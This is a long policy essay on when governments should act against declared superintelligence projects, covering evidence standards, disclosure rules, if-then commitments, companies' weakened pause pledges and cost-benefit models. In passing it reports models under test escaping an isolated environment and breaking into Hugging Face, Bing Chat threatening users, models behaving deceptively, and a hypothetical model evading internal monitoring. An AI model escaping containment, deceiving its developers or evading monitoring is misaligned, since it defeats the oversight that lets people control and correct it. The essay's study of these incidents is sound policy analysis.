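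Blaze Media's *Bern notice* (2026), a conservative column, accepts that the dangers Sanders and Casar describe are serious. Its main objection is that politics would influence a cabinet-level agency with the power to decide which AI systems may proceed. It also cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, but concedes that they do not prove a regulator would fail. The Sanders and Casar summary provides for a board of independent experts, but only to advise. Casado worries about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

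Waiting for a demonstrated capability would limit officials' discretion but not remove it, because someone would still have to choose the tests and interpret the results. Concern about officials' discretion is therefore at least as strong a reason for published criteria and court appeals as it is for waiting.

### Who wants to wait, and what they would do meanwhile

The recent debate began over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required AI developers to write safety commitments and keep them. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Bommasani and colleagues, seventeen academics in all, published their statement on 24 September. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

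Bommasani and colleagues want "highly committal" policy to meet a high standard of evidence, but they also want more research on risks, more transparency from developers, reports of harmful incidents and better defences against misuse. They suggest a registry of capable models and an early-warning system that tests models in the laboratory and then monitors how people use them.

Casado cites these academics in support of his position, but he takes their emphasis on marginal risk and leaves out most of the rest. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 he admitted to a conference audience that a venture capitalist was "clearly" biased and should not have been driving the debate over SB 1047. His firm, a16z, later put the position more constructively. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* calls for enforcement agencies to have the resources to apply existing law to AI, and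 for any new law to define the marginal risk it addresses.

Later work went further in supporting other kinds of early action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended ways of generating evidence in response to what it called an "evidence dilemma". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most developed recent version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

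Kapoor and colleagues classify opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe, both rank high on the first and low on the second. People who would protect existing institutions from any change have the opposite combination. Kapoor and colleagues rank high on both. They concede that delay can provide valuable time, but they put more weight on reforming institutions and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. For example, fixing vulnerable software helps whether the attacker is a superintelligence or a teenager.

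| | What they support now | What they oppose or would postpone | What evidence would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raus | Enforcing existing law, wider access to cyber-defences | Bans on kinds of model | Harmful conduct |
| Casado | Existing law | New rules for AI | A "reasonable understanding" of marginal risk, with no test named |
| ITIF | Safety research, testing and security work | A ban on future advances | None named |
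| Bommasani and colleagues | Transparency, monitoring, early warning | Highly committal policy | Specific capabilities or demonstrated harms, still to be listed |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Resilience, institutional reform, measuring AI research | Slowing AI as the main defence | Tests of open-ended research, with no set response |

Raus and Casado come closest to opposing early action in principle, but even they make exceptions. Raus thinks a federal framework for AI is necessary, and Casado thinks export restrictions on computer chips have probably done some good.

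### What evidence would be enough

A government could wait for harm to occur, for a laboratory demonstration, or for a forecast whose method others can check. Harm is the hardest evidence to dispute, but the least useful if it is irreversible. A laboratory result comes earlier but may not carry over to the outside world. A forecast comes earliest and rests on the most assumptions.

Few people who want to wait for evidence would accept a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the risk from AI as capable as humans is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Castro also complains that the ban rests on predictions. The remaining kinds of evidence are demonstrations and harm, and anyone who asks for either should be able to describe an example they would accept.

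In 2024, the newsletter Transformer argued that people who call for evidence-based policy should name concrete triggers for regulation in advance. It agreed that nobody had yet seen AI cause a catastrophe, but added that governments would ideally never see one. It suspected that those who refused to name triggers were "merely" interested in "forestalling any regulation at all". That may be unfair to some of them, since good triggers are hard to design, but until they name one, no event can establish that governments should stop waiting.

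Casado's standard is hard to apply to a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk reports that they reached four other services as well. A reader of Casado's essay could argue that the marginal risk is small because human hackers already do this, or that software breaking into a company when nobody told it to is exactly the new class of risk he had in mind. The essay doesn't explain how to decide between these readings. The incident clearly meets Raus's standard, because it is a hack, but his response is better access to defensive technology. Castro wrote his statement weeks after the disclosure and did not say what further evidence would change his mind.

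Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches particular capabilities and harms to policy responses, so that people who disagree about which of these will occur can still agree on how to respond if they do. The blueprint makes their position testable in principle, but they deferred its entries to later meetings.

Kapoor, Narayanan and others tested whether AI can do open-ended research, which forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume. They reported the results in mid-2026 in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both.

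The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. They spent less than half of one budget and answered criticism by adding caveats. The experiment is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. It still gives sceptics evidence from a test that future agents could pass. OpenAI's own figures partly support the result. Its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, but still struggled with research judgment, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues call such tests an early warning but have not committed to any particular restriction if an agent passes.

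### Sceptical claims that results have overtaken

Several sceptics made claims specific enough to be proved wrong. In 2023 O'Shaughnessy observed that huge investments in self-driving vehicles had "yet to pay off". Fifteen months later Casado cited cars that drive more safely than people as a reason to leave AI alone. O'Shaughnessy also credited AI's scientific discoveries to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form suited to AI. That no longer describes the field, since AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics.

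Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion (recorded in their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil). A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argued that results had falsified these predictions or soon would. The prediction about persuasion has held up badly, since language models have matched or beaten human persuaders in experiments.

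Doubts that AI has dangerous abilities have also become harder to defend. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, avoided the question of whether AI models have abilities that matter to national security. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, from April 2026, argued that such doubts were once tenable but no longer were after Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber. In September Townhall still described AI as a set of narrow tools rather than autonomous agents with desires, and named Hugging Face's chief executive among the people who regard such talk as marketing. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted with a good deal of autonomy, whether or not they had desires.

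These failures undermine the sceptics' forecasts more than their principle that governments should wait for evidence of capability. Some of that evidence has now arrived, so a consistent sceptic should support more action than in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues have adjusted in roughly this way, since their argument no longer depends on AI being weak.

### The reply: waiting can stop the evidence from appearing

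Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the fullest reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but point out that AI companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it or even write it down. A government that demands evidence before making any rules may therefore never get it.

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers also warn companies against writing down dangers. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a design flaw, an opposing lawyer may one day read the email to a jury. A prudent company therefore has a reason to keep few records unless the law requires them.

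The evidence that does appear can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of that record. Industry also produces much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 statement, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that it did not disclose. The academics later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

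Casper and colleagues also note that industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all promoted doubt about the science and argued that it was too early to act. The paper prints three passages with the subject blacked out, and it is hard to tell which is which. They come from a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 article against climate action, and the Lofgren letter on SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

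The resemblance to earlier industries that asked for proof is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. By 1965 smokers were already dying and researchers had measured the effect, whereas nobody has measured the effect of a superintelligence. The list of historical cases also includes only dangers that were real. It would leave out any industry that asked for proof in much the same words and turned out to be right.

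The paper's stronger argument does not depend on the history. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

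They list fifteen such measures. Developers would register their most advanced systems, report their computing, assess risks and have outsiders do the same, and disclose serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare one developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government institute for AI, and none of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts make that comparison.

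The distinction also answers part of the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary. A badly chosen limit on computing can do real damage if it is used to decide who may build a model, but if it is used only to decide who must register, the mistake means extra paperwork for some developers. Independent risk assessments would cost more, although the largest developers had already promised to do some of this work.

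Critics may worry that disclosure leads to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the point of evidence-based policy. People who want evidence before regulation will find that reply hard to reject. Mandatory reports would also discourage empty announcements, since a company that promised investors a superintelligence would have to describe the same project to a regulator, with penalties for lying.

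This argument refutes the view that governments should add no new rules for AI until they understand its marginal risk, because disclosure is one of the main ways they could come to understand it. It has much less force against Bommasani and colleagues, who already wanted transparency and differ largely on how much the law should require. It does not justify banning superintelligence, because a ban is a substantive rule, and Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone one. Advocates of a ban would have to show separately that governments could no longer stop a danger by the time the reports revealed it.

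## The case for responses that grow with the evidence

Disclosure rules impose so little burden that governments can adopt them in response to an announcement alone, but a ban imposes so much that many people want more evidence first. This suggests a middle position, in which a stated aim justifies immediate steps that are light and mostly reversible, such as reporting, inspection, protection for whistleblowers and preparation for harsher measures. Governments would take more burdensome steps only after seeing evidence that officials had specified in advance.

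*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes an "evidence dilemma," a term it takes from an international scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Acting on thin evidence may achieve nothing, but by the time better evidence arrives it may be too late to act. A graduated response reduces both risks. It starts with reports, so less is lost if early action achieves nothing, and officials are already watching when the evidence changes, so they are less likely to act too late. This argument does not settle how probable the danger must be before even the reports are worthwhile.

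### From an announcement to a halt

A government could pair evidence with action roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Strongest action it supports | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| The project states the aim | Registration, regular reports, whistleblower protection | Paperwork |
| It has money, staff and equipment on a scale that fits the aim | Inspection, outside testing, preparations for a halt | Staff time, some risk of leaked secrets |
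| Tests show it nearing an ability that officials named in advance | A licence for the next stage, with safeguards as a condition | Months of delay |
| It has the ability, and its safeguards fail outside tests | A halt to further development, limits on chips | Lost products and revenue |
| It carries on regardless | Closure and prosecution | Possibly the whole company |

Suppose a company called Halcyon, which has eleven employees and rents its computers, announces that it will build superintelligence within five years. Under a graduated response, it would have to register, report its computing use twice a year and tell its staff how to contact the regulator. If it was only trying to impress investors, it may never go beyond this stage, and these requirements will have done little harm to anyone.

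In the second year Halcyon raises $4 billion and orders 50,000 chips. Inspectors now visit, and outside specialists test its models. In the third year the tests show that a model can do most of the research tasks that take Halcyon's staff a week. Officials had named that ability in advance, so Halcyon needs a licence before it trains a successor. The licence requires it to monitor what its models do inside the company. The outside testers then find that a model can evade the monitoring. Halcyon must stop developing more capable models until it fixes the problem and the monitoring passes, but it may keep selling the old ones.

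Halcyon's announcement put it on the register a year before its purchases would have. But if only announcements triggered the duty to report, companies would learn to keep quiet, so the duty should also apply to anyone with enough chips. The steps are also less reversible than they look, because a regulator cannot take back a leaked trade secret and a company that halts for a year may lose its best researchers. Officials would need permission to skip steps, because a project might go from an unimpressive test result to a dangerous one between two reports.

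### Evidence short of a demonstration

How early officials can strengthen their response depends on what they accept as evidence. The 2025 California report, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, counts theory, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with past cases as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It notes that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

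The example is more useful for judging harm than for judging feasibility. By 1945, physicists had measured nuclear fission and had a good theory of it, but they still tested the plutonium bomb in New Mexico because they were not sure its complicated design would work. There is no comparable theory of what a given amount of computing will produce. So officials can conclude from theory that a superintelligence nobody controls would be dangerous, but they will need other evidence to judge whether Halcyon is close to building one.

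The California report uses historical cases to argue for early safeguards. Specialists had warned about weak internet security for years before 1988, when Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a self-copying program that reached 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Officials prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these became harder to fix as the network grew. The report also cites ExxonMobil's internal climate models, which predicted warming fairly accurately while the company stressed uncertainty in public. If outsiders had been able to check those models, they would have had good evidence long before most of the harm.

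The report endorsed no particular bill, but in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which resembled its advice. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It also allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

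These are the less burdensome steps in the first row of the table and part of the second. SB 53 does not specify where a developer must set its thresholds or require it to stop at any of them. Federal policy has relied more on persuasion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated" steps similar to one Anthropic had taken voluntarily, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access.

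### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment sets one step of a graduated response in advance. If an AI model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay its work until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example concerns weapons. The "if" part, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that could coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical, biological or other weapon of mass destruction. For example, a model would count if it gave someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, more than a 10 percent chance of success. Under the "then" part, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this help, and must store it where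 terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

Somebody then has to test whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Testers could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 only asked the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that fails such questions is probably not much use to a terrorist, but one that passes may still be unable to guide somebody through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore recommends making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that a model is close to having the ability.

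The companies decided whether their models had crossed a threshold. Some gave their boards a role and said they intended to commission outside audits. Karnofsky did not think this would be enough in the long run. He wanted qualified external auditors and eventually regulation, because he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

The safeguards also need to exist before a model reaches the tripwire. Defences against misuse take research, and protecting a model from theft can mean changing how a whole company works. If nothing is ready, the developer must either halt for a long time or break its commitment. Karnofsky saw an advantage in committing early, since a company that expects to reach a tripwire in two years can start hiring now.

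If-then commitments also offer a compromise between people who disagree about the future. People who expect dangerous abilities soon can expect safeguards soon too, and those who doubt the abilities will ever arrive agree to little more than some testing. By 2024, sixteen companies had made such commitments, promising to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

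### Building the brakes first

Governments need to prepare as well. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that they should build the ability to restrain AI development, which he calls "building the brakes", before they decide whether to use it. He reasons that in some realistic scenarios, making AI safe will take more time than a race would allow, and that anyone who accepts this but opposes every means of slowing down is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

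Being able to slow AI development requires giving up much less than actually slowing it, though Carlsmith thinks some slowing would be worthwhile too. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, with the threshold depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that yearly reduction for a few years, but perhaps not for decades. He therefore wants restraint that applies again at each stage of development, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next stage, and he is wary of demanding near-certain proof of safety.

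In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh complains that almost nobody in the American government takes AI companies seriously when they say they intend to build superintelligence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work.) To prepare, he would set up a small congressional committee, perhaps for two years, with the power to subpoena the heads of the AI laboratories. He would also have officials compile a registry of advanced chips and their owners.

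Marsh's most useful proposal is to develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, so that AI companies could keep selling their existing products during a halt in training. Without it, the only sure way to stop training might be to unplug the chips, which would destroy most of the companies' revenue and make them fight the measure. Developing the equipment early would make a later halt less costly, which is a better argument for preparing now than the general advice to be ready. Marsh adds that waiting makes any agreement with China harder to verify, because there are more chips to find each year and China is building its own supply chain.

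Governments can also prepare a treaty before it restrains anyone. Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them, so a government can join without restricting itself while its rivals carry on. Carlsmith's model of a race between two countries helps explain why this could work for AI. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, rushing too could lower the risk from 60 percent to 50, so you have a reason to do it. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, so you may well prefer to hold back too. Each country would then want to keep a promise to hold back that applied only if the other had made the same promise.

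The condition for an agreement to take effect has to be well chosen. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states and took effect in 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because it needs ratification by all 44 states on a list and several of them have not ratified. An AI agreement would need the United States and China, but requiring many other states to join would give each of those states a veto.

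Carlsmith has serious doubts about international restraint. Governments can count data centres far more easily than they can detect secret research into better methods. By one estimate, the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Inspectors checking the safety of an American system would also learn how it worked, and the United States would worry that they might tell China. Carlsmith also fears that a body strong enough to enforce the rules would hold too much power. He is more optimistic about regulation within one country, where an agency can certify AI without building it, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

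### Whether the thresholds hold

The weakness of the graduated approach is that whoever sets a threshold can move it once a project reaches it, when moving it is most profitable. The companies' promises to pause are the best available test of how serious this problem is.

Under Anthropic's original commitment, its safety levels "implicitly" required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

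Anthropic had already made its policy easier to satisfy in two ways. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company downgraded one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without help. Reaching it would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only further tests. In May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasonable explanations for both changes. For example, it argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk that these safeguards addressed.

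In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pause commitment. Under Version 3.4, in effect since July, it promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation many people fear most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

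The remaining threshold leaves plenty of room for judgment. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled sounds very close to this, but it covered well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI's abilities as a whole. Anthropic decides whether that difference matters.

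Other companies' promises also had exceptions, either from the start or later. OpenAI's 2023 framework, as Karnofsky reports, allowed further development only of models it rated "high" risk or below after safeguards, so a "critical" rating meant stopping. Its April 2025 revision kept a halt at the critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. Google DeepMind's first framework already allowed an alternative to pausing. If safeguards were not ready, the company would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols". In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not mitigate. By September 2026, when Sanders's office quoted companies' promises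 to pause, Anthropic had already withdrawn its unconditional one.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The second reason was that governments had not acted as the evidence accumulated. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

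Competition strengthened the third reason. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is plausible, but every leading company could make it at the same time. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

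Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always allowed revision, including when other developers did not make similar commitments, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz preferred that the company openly back away from its commitments than silently break them, but concluded that it had basically given up on hard commitments.

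Anthropic has also acted cautiously at times. In 2025 it activated its stricter safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out the danger, which is how a buffer should work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also met one of its new non-binding goals early, by developing an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards that did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic did this without the old pledge, but it can end the pause whenever it likes, and a pause in release need not stop training. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable,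 but he wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would remove part of the decision from his control.

Changing a threshold is not always an evasion. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI ever behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done these things, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now. Perhaps they should, but anyone writing that promise in 2020 would have been guessing which signs mattered, and a bad guess should not bind everyone permanently.

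The companies' experience is strong evidence against letting a developer judge its own thresholds, but weaker evidence against having thresholds. An outside body could decide when a model had crossed one, and a law could bind all the competitors in a country. Legislatures can also weaken their own rules under pressure, but they usually have to do so in public. SB 53 already requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators could go further by applying a relaxed threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. A developer could then still correct a bad threshold, but could not relax it to excuse a model that had just crossed it.

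## How likely a threat must be before action pays

A legislature that sets a legal threshold for action has to decide how much danger justifies how much cost. Economists usually compare options by expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. For a declared project, this calculation requires only a few quantities, and the probability of danger is not always the most important.

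### Acting now or waiting

Let p be the probability that the project causes a loss L if nobody interferes. Acting now costs C, whether or not the project was dangerous, and removes a share e of the danger. A government that waits may still get credible evidence in time to act. Let d be the chance of this if the project is in fact dangerous. Late action costs K and removes a share f of the danger. If the evidence never points to a harmless project by mistake, the expected costs are:

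Acting now = C + p(1 − e)L

Waiting = p(1 − df)L + pdK

Suppose a threat has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Early and late action each cost $5 billion and remove 80 percent of the danger. Acting now has an expected cost of $9 billion, made up of $5 billion for the action and $4 billion for the remaining danger. If evidence has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time, waiting has an expected cost of $12.05 billion, nearly all of it from unprevented harm. If the chance is 90 percent, the expected cost of waiting falls to $5.69 billion. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 69 percent.

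Now suppose a reporting rule costs 0.1 and raises the chance of timely evidence from 50 to 80 percent. Waiting with the rule in place then has an expected cost of 7.38, which is lower than acting now or waiting without the rule.

Warning time can therefore matter more than whether the danger is 2 or 5 percent likely. In this example, officials should act at either probability if the chance of timely evidence is 50 percent, and wait at either if it is 90 percent.

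The case for a graduated response left open how probable a danger must be before even reports are worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, with these figures, the reporting rule is worthwhile once the probability of the loss exceeds about 1 in 2,400. That threshold is low, but the threat from someone with a plan and no laboratory might still fall below it.

### When warning time matters less

The lesson about warning time does not hold when the danger is very improbable or action is very expensive. It also matters less when action is so cheap that there is little reason to delay. With the other figures from the example unchanged, the table shows how likely timely evidence must be for waiting to cost less than acting now.

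| Cost of acting now | Danger 0.5% likely | Danger 2% likely | Danger 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 75% | Above 94% | Above 99% |
| 5 | Waiting always costs less | Above 69% | Above 94% |
| 20 | Waiting always costs less | Waiting always costs less | Above 75% |

In the cells where waiting always costs less, the action costs more than the harm it would be expected to prevent, so acting would not be worthwhile even if no warning would come. At the top right, the action costs so little compared with the danger that only a near-certain warning would justify waiting. The right-hand column uses the lower end of Dario Amodei's range for the probability of a catastrophe from AI. People who accept that figure can favour early action without being very pessimistic about getting a warning in time. How much to trust such estimates is a separate question, and so is the chance of timely evidence.

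Timely evidence also helps less if late action works badly. By the time the evidence arrives, a project may have more money, more allies and copies of its work in several countries. If late action removed only half the danger instead of 80 percent, the expected loss from waiting in the original example would be 11.09 even with a 90 percent chance of timely evidence, so acting now would be better.

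False alarms also make waiting worse, especially if late action is violent. Suppose governments wrongly judge one harmless project in ten to be dangerous. If late action causes a loss of 5, these false alarms add only about 0.5 to the expected loss from waiting. If late action means a war that causes a loss of 100, they add 9.8, and the total expected loss from waiting rises to 17.2, even though governments would catch a dangerous project 90 percent of the time.

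The losses from early action are hard to estimate because people respond to rules that do not yet exist. Gans (2024), an economic study of how fast society should adopt AI, cites research finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law. A legislature could therefore cause some of the losses from a ban just by debating it seriously.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

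A government that waits spends nothing on countering a project that turns out to be harmless. Economists have studied this advantage most closely for irreversible decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, credits the idea to two works from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry.

The chapter's example is a forest that its owner could clear for farming, which would be worth 100. If preserved, the forest might be worth 180 because it contains something valuable, such as plants that yield new medicines, or it might be worth only 20. If the two values are equally likely, the expected value is also 100, so clearing the forest and preserving it for good seem equally worthwhile. But suppose that a year's survey would reveal the forest's value and cost 10 in lost crops. The owner could then keep the forest if it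 was worth 180 and otherwise farm it for 90. The average is 135, so waiting is worth 35 more than committing to either option today.

This extra 35 is the quasi-option value, and it exists only because the owner can learn during the delay. If the survey could not distinguish a valuable forest from a poor one, the owner would only lose 10 by delaying.

People who want governments to wait for evidence about AI can use this argument, since a ban has irrecoverable costs. But in the forest example, the irreversible step was development. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) concluded that efficient policy would generally involve some restriction of development. The argument was originally a reason for developers to wait, and only later became a reason for regulators to wait as well.

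Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". If a power company has to install expensive equipment to reduce pollution, it cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to delay requiring the equipment. But pollution can also do permanent damage to a lake or the climate, which is a reason to act sooner. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses both effects. Which effect is larger depends on how uncertain people are and how quickly they will learn.

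In environmental models, the money sunk in a policy often matters more than the irreversibility of the damage. Sims notes this when introducing a model that revisits the result for damage that becomes irreversible past a tipping point. If its critics are right, superintelligence would have a very severe tipping point, which is a good reason to restrain the last steps towards it. It is a weaker reason to restrain early research, which may be how people learn whether there is any danger.

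In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the same theory to argue that when regulators do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. That means spending a little now to keep the choice open. Joe Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes before deciding whether to use them is one such option. Another is equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Either might cost much less than a halt.

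### Adopting a risky technology slowly

The calculations so far assume that a government chooses only once between acting and waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a government that can adjust its choice for decades as it learns. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage in each sector that has adopted it will be proportional to the technology's power, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back.

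At the start nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, so each year without one slightly lowers the chance that one ever will. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's formula, the chance would fall to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

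A sector should switch when its immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to strike soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology afterwards, and how much harm would follow. Adoption is therefore gradual. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption usually speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

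A better technology can call for slower adoption. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong, and its later benefits are so large that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For smaller damages, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

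Acemoglu and Lensman do not assume that anyone dislikes risk for its own sake, so their case for going slowly rests entirely on learning and irreversibility. They also find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast, because each bears only part of the damage it might cause. In theory, a separate tax for each sector could correct this. Officials who do not know enough to set these taxes can still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

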